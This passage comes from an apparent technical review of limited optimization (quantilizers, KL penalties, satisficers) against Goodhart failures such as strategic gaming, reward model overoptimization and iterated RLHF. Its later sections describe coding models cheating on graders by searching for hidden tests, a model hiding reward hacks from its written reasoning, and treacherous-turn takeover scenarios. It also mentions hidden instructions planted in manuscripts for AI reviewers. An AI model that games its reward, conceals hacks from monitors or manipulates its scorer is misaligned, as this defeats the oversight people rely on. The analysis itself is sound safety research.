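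A KL penalty tends to preserve what a model learns from such documents. Suppose a poisoned model recommends one manufacturer in 90% of its answers to questions containing a certain phrase. If the scorer rates those answers the same as honest ones, KL regularization leaves the share at 90% for every β. If the scorer rates them 2 points lower, the share falls to 55% at β = 1 and to 0.3% at β = 0.25. A quantilizer with this better scorer reduces the share to 80% at q = 0.5 and to zero at q = 0.1.

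A limit on optimization protects the user from a gamed scorer by keeping the system near its base distribution. If an outsider has corrupted the base distribution instead, staying near it exposes the user to that corruption, so stronger optimization is safer. A designer who suspects both problems can't address them both with any setting of β or q.

### When gaming pays

The discussion so far has taken the amount of gaming as given. Research on strategic classification examines how people will respond to a rule, and so how much gaming the rule will cause. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model, in which a designer publishes a rule for accepting people and each person may then alter their own features at a cost. In the paper's example, a school learns that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success. If the school admits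 children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books.

A person in this model games the rule only if being accepted is worth more than the cheapest change that achieves it. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, extend the condition to rules that accept people with some probability. Gaming then pays when

prize × rise in the chance of selection > cost of gaming.

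Limited optimization acts on the middle term. Whether it helps depends on whether the candidates compete for one prize or can each win one.

#### One prize

Suppose the drafting system picks one of 1,000 sellers' pages to recommend. The recommendation is worth $10,000, and a seller can rewrite a page to reach the top of the ranking for $500. Under a maximizer, the first seller to do so gains $10,000. A 1% quantilizer picks at random from the top ten pages, so a place among them is worth $1,000. That is still more than a rewrite costs, so sellers will keep rewriting pages until rewritten pages fill all ten places. Under a 10% quantilizer, a place in the top 100 is worth only $100, which is less than the cost of a rewrite, so no seller games the ranking.

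Gaming goes from complete to none at q = 2%, where a place in the top fraction is worth exactly $500. On this reckoning, weak selection eliminates gaming by removing the reason for it, which is a much larger effect than you would expect from the cap on harm.

A milder rule also makes gaming easier by lowering the score that a page has to reach, but this matters less because the value of a place falls too. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from q = 1% to q = 10% lowers the cut-off from 2.3 standard deviations above average to 1.3, while the value of a place falls by a factor of ten.

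But this result depends on the rewriting costing $500. If a language model can do it for $50, a place in the top 10% is again worth more than it costs, and the designer needs q above 20% to deter sellers. At $5, no quantilizer deters every seller, because even a place in the top 99% is worth about $10 to a page that would otherwise miss it.

Some real gaming takes very little effort. In 2025, readers discovered that some authors had told AI reviewers to recommend acceptance, using text in their manuscripts that was too small or too pale for people to notice. Adding a line like that takes a minute. Companies also write web pages to sway AI assistants, as they long have for search engines, and once a company has a template, the next page takes almost no work. When gaming is this easy, any rule that favours high scores leaves people a reason to do it.

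If pages are easy to make, a seller can also exploit the quantilizer by posting many of them. The quantilizer caps each page's chance of being chosen separately, so a seller who can't raise one page's chance above 1 in 100 can still raise the total by adding pages. If a 10% quantilizer starts with 1,000 honest pages, adding 112 high-scoring copies fills the whole top 10%.

#### A prize for everyone who passes

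Now suppose the system lists every filter whose page scores above a threshold, and a listing is worth $10,000 to the seller regardless of how many other filters are listed. Raising a page's score costs $4,000 per point, so a seller will pay for up to 2.5 points. If honest scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, sellers respond as follows.

| Threshold | Sellers who game | Lowest honest score that gets listed |
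|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 5.5 |
| 7 | 67% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 77% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 49% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 1.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 makes gaming more common, because more sellers can then reach the prize, which is no smaller. Gaming becomes rare again at 4, because most sellers don't need to cheat to pass, but the list then includes almost everyone.

The usual remedy in this setting is a stricter threshold. In Braverman and Garg's example, people have scores from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the prize. A threshold of 50 would let in people who started at 48 and 49. A threshold of 52 keeps them out and accepts everyone who is qualified, though those at 50 and 51 now have to pay for points they shouldn't need. Braverman and Garg count this expense as a cost of gaming even when every decision is correct.

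Lower targets can still be sensible when people would otherwise compete endlessly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests that salespeople with a fixed target for their bonus are less likely to steal credit or pester customers. It also warns that people can turn a limit into a target, as airlines did with the maximum working hours for flight crews.

Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard without some structure in how much effort it takes to change features. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can find even a rule that small adjustments can't improve. But Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the effort is roughly one quantity that depends on the new features minus another that depends on the old ones. In a test on spam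 reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier once there was a small amount of gaming, even when their estimate of the spammers' effort was wrong.

### Flatter rules

A designer can also make the outcome depend less steeply on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much less in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Each agent has a natural score η, which the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The designer gives each agent an allocation equal to the observed score times a sensitivity s, plus a constant. (The paper writes s as β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Agents respond by raising their scores in proportion to s, so the observed score is η + m · s · γ, where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate.

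If m = 1 and η and γ are independent with variance 1, the average squared error of the allocation is

(1 − s)² + s⁴.

The (1 − s)² part comes from ignoring real differences between agents, and the s⁴ part from rewarding gaming.

| Rule | Sensitivity s | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 |
| Fit the rule to data from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1 |
| Refit to new data until the rule stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
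| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who expects no gaming does no better than one who ignores the score. Refitting the rule to the gamed data recovers most of the loss and gives a sensitivity of 0.68. The best rule is even less sensitive to the score, because a sensitivity slightly below 0.68 reduces gaming immediately and uses the data almost as well. A regression on the data from the best rule would give a sensitivity of 0.74, but the designer has to keep the lower one, because raising it would bring the gaming back.

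This is the best theoretical support for limited optimization against adversaries, but the improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is modest. The direction can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might value the ability to study for a test. In this example, if gaming ability deserves more than about 38% of the weight, the best rule is steeper than the one refitting reaches.

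The loss also comes from differences in how much agents game the score. If everyone raises their score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) finds that applicants competing for places can all put in effort and still keep the rank they started with.

Frankel and Kartik assume that the designer is important enough for agents to respond to its particular rule. That may be true of Google or Amazon, but it isn't true of a small company's assistant. If sellers write their pages to sway the largest assistants, a mild rule at the small company won't reduce gaming on the web, and the company will get only the ordinary benefit of a quantilizer on a contaminated base. In a competitive market, each firm also has a reason to use the data as fully as possible, even though all of them would get better data if they agreed not to.

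### When the rule changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this to any prediction that affects what it predicts. It replaces the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results from using the rule θ. For a quantilizer, both the base distribution and the share of it that outsiders have gamed then depend on q.

Suppose the share of drafts that are gamed is proportional to the value of a place in the top fraction, so that it is 1% at q = 0.1 and 0.2% at q = 0.5. The 10% quantilizer then shows a gamed draft 10% of the time and the 50% quantilizer 0.4% of the time, a 25-fold reduction. If the share were fixed, the reduction would be only fivefold. So if the gamers are responding to this system, a designer who estimates the benefit of a milder rule from existing data will underestimate it.

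Perdomo and colleagues call a rule stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, though it needn't be the best rule overall. In their example, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. With a true effect of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, ordinary learning gives a coefficient of 0.20, the stable rule has 0.25, and the best rule has 0.33. The best rule is steeper than the stable one because stronger predictions make the coin more predictable. Frankel and Kartik's result is the opposite because stronger incentives make scores less informative.

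A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable rules to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. If a drafting system's rule has filled the web with confident pages, confident pages may be the best ones available.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best rules lie close together if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the rule causes only a limited change in the data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, identifies this smoothness assumption about the data as the main difference from models that start with what agents want. The assumption fails badly in the example with 1,000 sellers, where lowering q from just above 2% to just below it takes gaming from none to complete.

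### Random choice

Braverman and Garg show that a random rule can beat every fixed one. Suppose half the candidates are qualified, half aren't, and an unqualified candidate can pass for a qualified one by giving up something worth half as much as being accepted. Any fixed rule is right 50% of the time, because it ends up treating everyone alike. A rule that always accepts candidates who look qualified, and accepts the others half the time, gives nobody a reason to pretend, so it is right 75% of the time.

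They also prove that, under mild conditions on costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to game the score does at least as well as any other rule, after subtracting the effort that qualified people waste. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of raising the score.

A quantilizer also chooses at random, but a small change in score can make a large difference near its cut-off. A page just below the cut-off has no chance and a page just above it has a full share, so sellers near the cut-off have the most to gain from a small change. Under KL regularization, a page's chance rises smoothly with its score, by at most 1/(4β) per point. If the prize is $10,000 and each point costs $500, β = 5 or more makes gaming unprofitable for every seller, however far they could raise their scores. But if honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, β = 5 raises the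 average score by only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit of choosing by score is lost.

Random rules are also hard to stick to. Once nobody is gaming, the designer can see who is qualified and would do better by accepting them without randomizing. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule that beats the best fixed rule has this weakness. A developer who adopted a mild quantilizer to discourage sellers from gaming would find that the top-scoring page was excellent and not gamed, and might reasonably start recommending it every time. Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisier instead, because it is easier to commit to not collecting data than to not using it.

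A designer can also choose the scorer at random. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that the best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best single rule, because a mixture can put all its weight on one rule. It also shows that a mixture is strictly better when the best single rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that agents can't game at the same time. Ordinary quantilizers don't get this advantage because they randomize over the options, so the seller still knows which scorer to game.

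In the example with 1,000 sellers and a 1% quantilizer, suppose the system picks one of four scorers at random, and fooling each one takes a different $500 trick. Gaming one scorer now gains a seller $250 on average, and gaming all four costs $2,000 for a gain of $1,000. Sellers therefore have no reason to game the score, even though q hasn't changed. If a single trick fools all four scorers, the extra three don't deter gaming.

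### Secrecy, several measures and audits

Garrabrant's advice to keep the proxy secret works best for a score that a designer uses once. Manheim notes that people infer a secret measure from who gets rewarded, and recommends changing it after use, as examiners do with test questions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer the credit agency SCHUFA's secret scoring formula.

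Keeping the rule secret can also hurt the designer. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus the error when they respond to the published rule. Suppose a designer sets a threshold of 7, expecting good sellers with honest scores of 6 to raise their scores to 7. If the sellers believe the threshold is 6.9, they stop there, and the system rejects them all. People who game a rule cluster just above where they think the threshold is, so a small mistake in their estimate affects many of them.

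Secrecy can help, but it often made results much worse in experiments on loan data. It did more harm to applicants with few social connections, who had less information to learn from. Secrecy also undermines attempts to deter gaming with a mild rule, because sellers can't respond to a q they don't know.

Using several measures makes gaming harder if each needs its own trick. But Manheim cautions that testing students in more subjects does nothing to stop those who cheat on tests. The designer can also wait until everyone has acted to set the weights on the measures, and then discard any measure that people have clearly gamed. Participants may see this as unfair, and it gives whoever sets the weights an opportunity for corruption.

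Audits add an expected penalty for gaming without changing the selection rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that faking stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is at least the advantage of faking over the best honest alternative. In the paper's example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so being caught instead of accepted is a loss of 2. With a 5% chance of detection, misreporting has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options have equal expected costs when the chance of detection is 20%.

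More checking than that is wasteful, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the stakes, so a firm can also save money by checking rarely and punishing severely. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm prefers this if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checking and lighter penalties.

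Audits look like the right tool against hidden instructions in manuscripts, since a program can search for invisible text and an author has a reputation to lose. They are less useful against an anonymous website, because its owner loses only the page and can quickly replace it.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* observes that an adversary can manipulate a few extreme options more easily than all of them, which favours mild selection. Garrabrant tentatively suggests an opposite approach, optimizing a very simple proxy very hard. For example, the drafting system could recommend the cheapest certified filter. Clever writing would then not help a manufacturer, who could win the recommendation only by cutting the price, but the user might end up with a filter that needs a new cartridge every week.

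## Many mild choices in a row

The caps on harm described so far apply to a single choice. An assistant that talks with a user for an hour makes many choices, and so does a developer who retrains a model every month. Each choice can stay close to normal while the whole sequence becomes very unusual.

### How the factor compounds

When a quantilizer writes T replies in a row, each chosen from drafts that fit the conversation so far, its 1/q limits multiply:

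Q(whole sequence) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ · D(whole sequence).

With q = 0.1 and ten replies, the factor is ten billion.

Suppose a user worried about lead in their water gets ten replies from the drafting system, and for each reply, one draft in ten is more reassuring than the evidence allows. One such reply does little harm because the other nine correct it, but ten in a row persuade the user to stop testing the water. The untuned system would send ten in a row in one conversation in ten billion, while the 10% quantilizer would do so every time if the scorer gives the most reassuring drafts the highest scores.

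The result is very different if ten users each ask one question and no answer affects the next. The harms then add up, and since each is at most ten times what the base distribution would cause, the total is too. The risk still grows with the number of answers. If one draft in 10,000 gives the dangerous advice about boiling, a 1% quantilizer can give it in 1% of answers. Over 100 questions, the chance of giving it at least once is then 63%, compared with 1% for the untuned system.

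Even when harm is additive, the factor can exceed 1/q, because earlier choices can also change which situations come up. By step t, the quantilizer may have made a situation (1/q)ᵗ⁻¹ times as likely as it would be under the base, so the expected harm at that step can be (1/q)ᵗ times the base's. For example, a user who has heard only reassurance might ask whether the water is safe for a baby's formula, a situation that few ordinary conversations would reach. Cohen and colleagues warn that even a reward that is rarely wrong can lead an agent into a very bad distribution of situations.

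The KL divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so ten replies from a 10% quantilizer can be 10 · ln 10, or 23 nats, from the base model. A limit on the total doesn't force a system to spread the divergence evenly across replies. A system limited to 10 nats over 100 replies could write 99 of them as the base model would and use all 10 nats on the other one. In that reply, it could be certain to produce a draft that the base model writes once in 22,000 tries.

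The same arithmetic applies within a single answer, because a language model writes one piece of text at a time. A system that picked every word from the better half of the candidates could make a 200-word answer 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) times as likely. The drafting system avoids this by writing a thousand complete answers and choosing among them.

### Quantilizing over whole policies

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A designer can avoid the compounding by having the quantilizer make one random choice at the start, among policies, which are rules for how to respond to whatever happens. The quantilizer draws many policies from a base distribution, ranks them by expected total score, picks one at random from the top fraction q, and follows it throughout. No sequence of actions, however long, becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was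 under the base distribution.

Suppose a conversation has ten replies whose scores are independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Largest increase in any sequence's probability | Average gain in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply from the top 1% | 10²⁰ times | 26.7 |
| Each reply from the top 63% | 100 times | 6.0 |
| Whole conversation from the top 1% | 100 times | 8.4 |

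Choosing among whole conversations gains more than choosing reply by reply under the same cap on the whole conversation. Either way, the cap removes most of the 26.7 points, and the loss grows with length. At q = 0.01, the gain per reply is 2.67/√T, which is 0.84 for ten replies and 0.08 for a thousand. If those thousand replies go to separate users and the harms just add up, the designer has given up nearly all the gain for unneeded protection. It seems sensible to quantilize over each stretch in which one choice affects another, such as a single conversation.

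The method also requires a safer base distribution, because harm now has to be rare over an entire run. If one draft in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, about 9.5% of thousand-answer runs will contain at least one instance. Such runs could make up the entire top 1% from which a 1% quantilizer samples.

Learning the base distribution one step at a time also becomes riskier as the number of steps grows. If an imitation of human behaviour does something no person would do at 1% of steps, 63% of its 100-step runs contain at least one such step. Learning from recordings of complete tasks avoids this problem, but such recordings are scarcer. Even for Carey's short computer games, the top 1% of recordings sometimes contained only a handful.

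Long tasks have large side effects too. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives several conditions for a quantilizer to be useful. Doing modestly better than a person has to be enough, the person must have conveyed everything important through the score or demonstrations, and the system must not make rare, unseen benefits rarer. For a fully autonomous task, the post treats both hidden harms and hidden benefits as unlimited because actions can have complex effects far into the future. Under that assumption, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

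Taylor suggested a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that might lose less performance. According to MIRI, it would keep the system's impact low in a restricted domain without requiring low impact overall. The drafting system might, for example, keep its health advice close to the base distribution and optimize its layout freely.

### When the base distribution moves

A developer could train the drafting system to imitate its own best drafts, then repeat the process with the trained system as the new base. With a 10% quantilizer and an unchanged scorer, the second round selects from the top 1% of the original distribution, and the tenth round selects from the top ten-billionth. *When to use quantilization* warns that schemes which alternate between imitating and optimizing can end up always taking the same action, with no limit on the loss.

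KL regularization behaves similarly if each round measures the penalty from the previous round's system. Each round multiplies a draft's probability by exp(U/β), up to a constant, so after k rounds

πₖ(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(k · U(x)/β).

Ten rounds at β = 5 therefore produce the same system as one round at β = 0.5. If every round instead measures the penalty from the original system, the penalty strength stays at β no matter how many rounds there are.

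### Retraining the scorer in rounds

Developers usually repeat training for a good reason, which is to replace the scorer with one that has seen the system's latest answers. The estimate in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that k rounds add b · d · ln k to the gold reward follows from its reinforcement learning formula, d · (a − b · ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. Every stage covers d/k, so the total is

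k · (d/k) · (a − b · ln(d/k)) = d · (a − b · ln d) + b · d · ln k.

The linear term, a · d, is unchanged, and the extra term offsets part of the decline. Each additional round helps less than the one before. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, and from three to four adds 0.29 · b · d.

The same steps work for the best-of-n formula, d · (a − b · d), if the model learns to write like its selected answers between rounds. The total becomes

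d · (a − b · d/k),

so k rounds divide the falling term by k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, one round leaves the gold reward where it started, two rounds raise it by 2 and four by 3. The linear term alone would give 4, and no amount of retraining can exceed that at this distance.

This derivation assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round and that the distances add. KL divergence is the square of the distance d, so if ten rounds of training push the same system in the same direction, and each round alone would produce a divergence of 1 nat, the total divergence is about 100 nats. KL divergences themselves add across separate replies, so ten replies that each diverge by 1 nat diverge by 10 nats in total. The researchers based the assumption that distances add on their training runs, where KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

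The formula can't hold for very large k. It implies that k rounds multiply the highest attainable gold reward by k, and in the reinforcement learning version the benefit at a fixed distance grows without limit. The researchers expected it to fail once the stages became too short. The supply of labels also limits the number of rounds. Their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so dividing 10,000 comparisons among ten rounds, and training each reward model only on its own share, might produce ten reward models that are nearly useless.

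### A test over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this kind of training on a small language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges and compared answers to 1,000 prompts per round. The reward models being optimized had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the system was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, if each round restarted from the original model, the score stayed positive even when the system moved far from that model. Training the reward model on the data from all the rounds worked best. A reward model trained only on the latest round's data also did much better than the first one, with no more data, so recent answers help even when the amount of data stays the same. Most methods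 improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last one's result, the system drifted further from the original model, overoptimized again in the second round, and never raised its average gold score above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers also became less varied, so later rounds had less to select from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result produced steady improvement but couldn't fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

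These results support retraining but not the formula's account of how it works. The formula describes one long path divided into stages, whereas the most reliable method started over each time and optimized again with a better scorer. The flattening after three rounds fits the formula's shape, but also many other explanations. Wolf and colleagues also used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, so the experiment provides little evidence about retraining combined with a strict limit.

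### The four failures from round to round

Retraining makes the system less sensitive to noise only if the noise is new each time. Suppose quality and noise have equal variance, and each round of KL regularization starts from the previous round's result. Reaching an average quality of 1 takes 1 nat of KL divergence if all four rounds use the same scorer. With four scorers whose errors are independent, it takes 0.625 nats, close to the 0.5 nats a perfect scorer would need. Keeping the old data helped in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, but it also makes the scorers share some errors, so less of the noise is new each round.

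Noise doesn't cancel across separate questions, even when it is drawn afresh for each one, because each choice favours drafts with lucky scores. In the earlier bell-curve example, a draft from the top 1% is overrated by 1.88 points on average. Over a hundred answers chosen this way, the total score is about 188 points too high.

Extremal failure can develop so gradually that no single round of training looks unusual. Take the scorer that fitted a straight line to answers of 100 to 500 words, although quality peaks at 1,000. Suppose the system's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and each round trains it to write like the longest 10% of its last batch while keeping the same spread. The average then rises by about 175 words per round. Quality starts at 6, rises to 8 after four rounds, when the average reaches 1,000 words, and falls to 3.5 after ten, when the average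 is about 2,050.

Fresh ratings would stop this because a line fitted to answers of around 1,000 words is flat, so the scorer would no longer reward extra length. But the system can still leave the tested range within a round. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high divergences in every round.

Fresh ratings may not correct a causal failure. In the earlier example of the user who believes that boiling removes lead, one round at β = 1 raises the share of drafts that agree with the user from 20% to 29%. If each round's penalty is measured from the previous round's system, the share reaches 75% after five rounds and 97% after ten. If the penalty is always measured from the original system, the share stays at 29%. New labels from people who like agreement would give the next scorer the same preference, so only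 the fixed base distribution protects the user here.

Other agents can use the time between rounds to learn the rule. Suppose a random-draw satisficer lists every page above a secret threshold between 0 and 10. A seller who can adjust a page's score and see whether the page is listed can halve the range of possible thresholds each round, and knows the threshold to within 0.1 after seven rounds. A quantilizer reveals less about any one page. If it recommends one of the top ten pages at random each round, any given one of them still has about a 10% chance of going 22 rounds without a recommendation, though each recommendation shows every seller a page worth copying.

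If the system also learns from the pages it selects, gamed pages can spread quickly. With a 10% quantilizer, they could grow from 1% of the base distribution to 10% after one round and 100% after two. A reply in the discussion of *when to use quantilization* makes a related point about hiring teachers by their students' test scores. Choosing at random from the teachers above a threshold works best when the amount of inflated performance is fixed, but teachers may all learn to exploit the test as much as they can.

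The system being trained could eventually become such an agent itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward models. The models in its experiments were too weak to do this.

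## Whether the four failures appear in a fixed order as optimization grows

A system that manipulates its own scorer would be an adversary, even though no outsider planted it. *Embedded Agency* claims that the four failures begin at successively higher levels of optimization power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a designer who optimizes weakly should meet only the milder failures, and limiting optimization should protect best against manipulation. The filter manufacturer example suggests otherwise, since even a 50% quantilizer gave the manufacturer half of what a 1% quantilizer did.

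The paper gives reasons for two of the four positions, but not for putting causal failure second. Extremal failure may not appear under weak optimization, which stays among typical options. Adversarial failure is even harder to observe, partly because outside adversaries wait until testing is over, and partly because adversaries that come from the system's own search don't appear until the search is powerful enough.

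### Manipulative plans inside the search

The argument about the system's own search doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions at the start. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant imagines a complicated search for a plan to get to Mars, which might find a plan to build a superintelligence that gets you there but also kills you. A large enough space of plans contains some that serve other aims, or that score well by influencing the scorer. A manipulative draft from the drafting system might contain a passage that makes the scorer award full marks regardless of the rest of the answer.

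Let ε be the share of manipulative drafts in the base distribution, and suppose they always get the top score. A system that shows the best of n drafts then shows a manipulative one whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The results below are for ε equal to one in a million.

| Drafts compared | Chance of showing a manipulative draft |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% |
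| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Noise matters much sooner. If quality and noise follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, the higher-scoring of two drafts is already overrated by 0.40 on average.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of drafts, so it chooses a manipulative draft with probability at most ε/q, where ε is the share of all drafts that are manipulative. If that share is one in a million, a 1% quantilizer shows a manipulative draft at most once in 10,000 answers. A satisficer that draws drafts at random until one passes its threshold shows one at most once in 50,000 answers if 5% of drafts pass. Neither limit applies to a satisficer that uses a powerful search to find a passing draft.

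Under KL regularization, the manipulative draft's share can again jump abruptly as β falls. If that draft scores 10 and every other draft scores 5, its share rises from about 2% at β = 0.5 to about 95% at β = 0.3. *Embedded Agency* warns of a similar problem with quantilizers, where accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly.

The paper also points out that a quantilizing system has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other systems. The cap can ensure that the system rarely chooses to build a maximizer, but it doesn't restrain a maximizer once it is built.

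The calculation with ε applies to any type of flaw that earns a top score. If one draft in five is padded, one in a hundred is a ramble and one in a million is manipulative, a quantilizer can end up showing only padded drafts at a strength of 5, only rambles at 100 and only manipulative drafts at a million. This is the order in *Embedded Agency*, but it comes entirely from how rare each flaw is. The case for the order therefore depends on manipulative options being rarer than merely strange ones.

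### A system that waits for power

Garrabrant's main AI example is about choosing a system rather than an answer. The goal V is that the system does what people want forever. The proxy U is that it does what they want in the training cases, where it doesn't have enough power to take over. W is the system's own goal for the universe, whatever that is. A system pursuing W can score perfectly on U, then abandon V once it has enough power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Garrabrant sees the same mechanism in an idealized predictor that considers every possible hypothesis, because some hypotheses might predict well for a while in order to manipulate the world with later predictions.

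*Embedded Agency* describes how such a system could arise without anyone designing it. A search over many possible systems may find one that also searches, and that system's objective only has to produce good results in the cases the developer checks. The paper cites evolution as a precedent. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things and have sometimes learned to manipulate evolution itself. That took an enormous amount of selection, which fits the claimed order.

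The quantilizer's cap still applies here, provided the harm from choosing a system includes everything it does later. If one trained system in 1,000 would eventually turn on its users, a random pick from the top 10% is such a system at most 1% of the time. But ε, the fraction of bad outputs, is hard to learn. Even for drafts that behave the same in tests as in use, a developer would need to test about three million and find none manipulative to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million is. Testing helps even less with systems that wait to turn on their users until they have power, because they pass every test the developer can run before then.

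*Embedded Agency* illustrates this with programs that should only ever print 1. Some print 1 for a long time and then print 0. As the permitted length of the programs increases, the longest such wait grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and so does the average wait. Watching a program for any practical length of time therefore gives little assurance. This result is about arbitrary programs, and trained networks are probably less extreme. But a system that is deliberately waiting can choose to fail when it would do the most damage, so a low average error rate gives little assurance either.

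### When the base distribution already contains gaming

The bound ε/q is reassuring only while ε is small. It was reasonable to assume a small ε for the GPT-3-series models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because they were too weak to manipulate their reward models.

Models now try to game their graders often enough for developers to study it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment that couldn't leak the answers, and nearly every model still searched for them. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some inspected the version-control system's stored objects directly or searched the filesystem for a newer copy of the source or hidden tests. Most of these attempts came on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak answers.

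*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple safety tests into text, each with a reward that the model could observe and a hidden reward for behaving safely. In several tests, frontier models with no training on the task earned high observed rewards but failed the hidden objective. The untuned system already games the reward in this way, so this kind of gaming is present at a strength of 1.

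Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at any coding problem pass the tests by cheating. On an easy problem, where 60% of attempts pass honestly, a satisficer that accepts any passing attempt returns a cheat 1.6% of the time. On a hard problem, where one attempt in 1,000 passes honestly, it returns a cheat 91% of the time. The satisficer applies the same lenient rule to both problems, and the model cheats at the same rate, but honest passes are much rarer on the hard problem.

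Training on such a base can make matters worse. Exact KL regularization with a pass-or-fail reward boosts every passing answer equally, so the ratio of cheats to honest passes doesn't change. In practice, a training update that favours one answer also affects similar answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* models training by small steps without a KL penalty, and proves that the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows whenever the sum of two terms is positive:

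- The first term is never negative, and it is larger when wrong answers already make up more of the accepted ones.
- The second is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. It can be negative, and large enough to stop the growth.

The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify gaming that a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning.

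Weaker optimization toward the score doesn't always fix the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled during training on strategies that earned reward but were unsafe, before they had ever tried the safe one. Rewarding varied choices, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution, didn't solve this.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. The model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also describes a small separate run in which training put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell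 by 61%. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Training made the model less likely to mention a hack in its reasoning, though the model may not have intended to hide anything. Someone who measured gaming by reading the reasoning would have concluded that it was declining when it was growing. These findings show that nobody can assume a one-in-a-million rate of manipulation for a modern base model. They don't amount to a treacherous turn, which would require the model to pursue an aim beyond the task.

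### Stronger selection and more capable systems

"Optimization power" can mean how hard a designer selects among options, or how capable the system producing those options is. The models of 2022 and 2026 differ mainly in capability. A more capable model can write a manipulative draft on its first try, where a weaker one might need a million tries. The order in *Embedded Agency* is plausible as a prediction of what happens as capability grows, at least for manipulation by the system itself. But q, β and a satisficer's threshold control only how hard the designer selects. If a designer keeps q at 1% but switches to a more capable base model, manipulation may go from negligible to extensive.

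Even with the base model fixed, the order has exceptions. Outside agents can plant text before the designer selects anything. A causal error can do harm from the first step if the covariance of score and quality is negative. Extremal failure can also be present before any selection. If developers tested a scorer on answers of up to 500 words, and the untuned system usually writes 1,000, every score is an extrapolation from the start.

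The argument that adversaries wait until testing is over is about when they act rather than how strongly the score is optimized. A seller who finds it profitable to game the score in the month after launch will do so whether q is 1% or 50%. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a limit on optimization to protect against outsiders, though a limit may still deter them by reducing what they can win.

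### Telling the types apart

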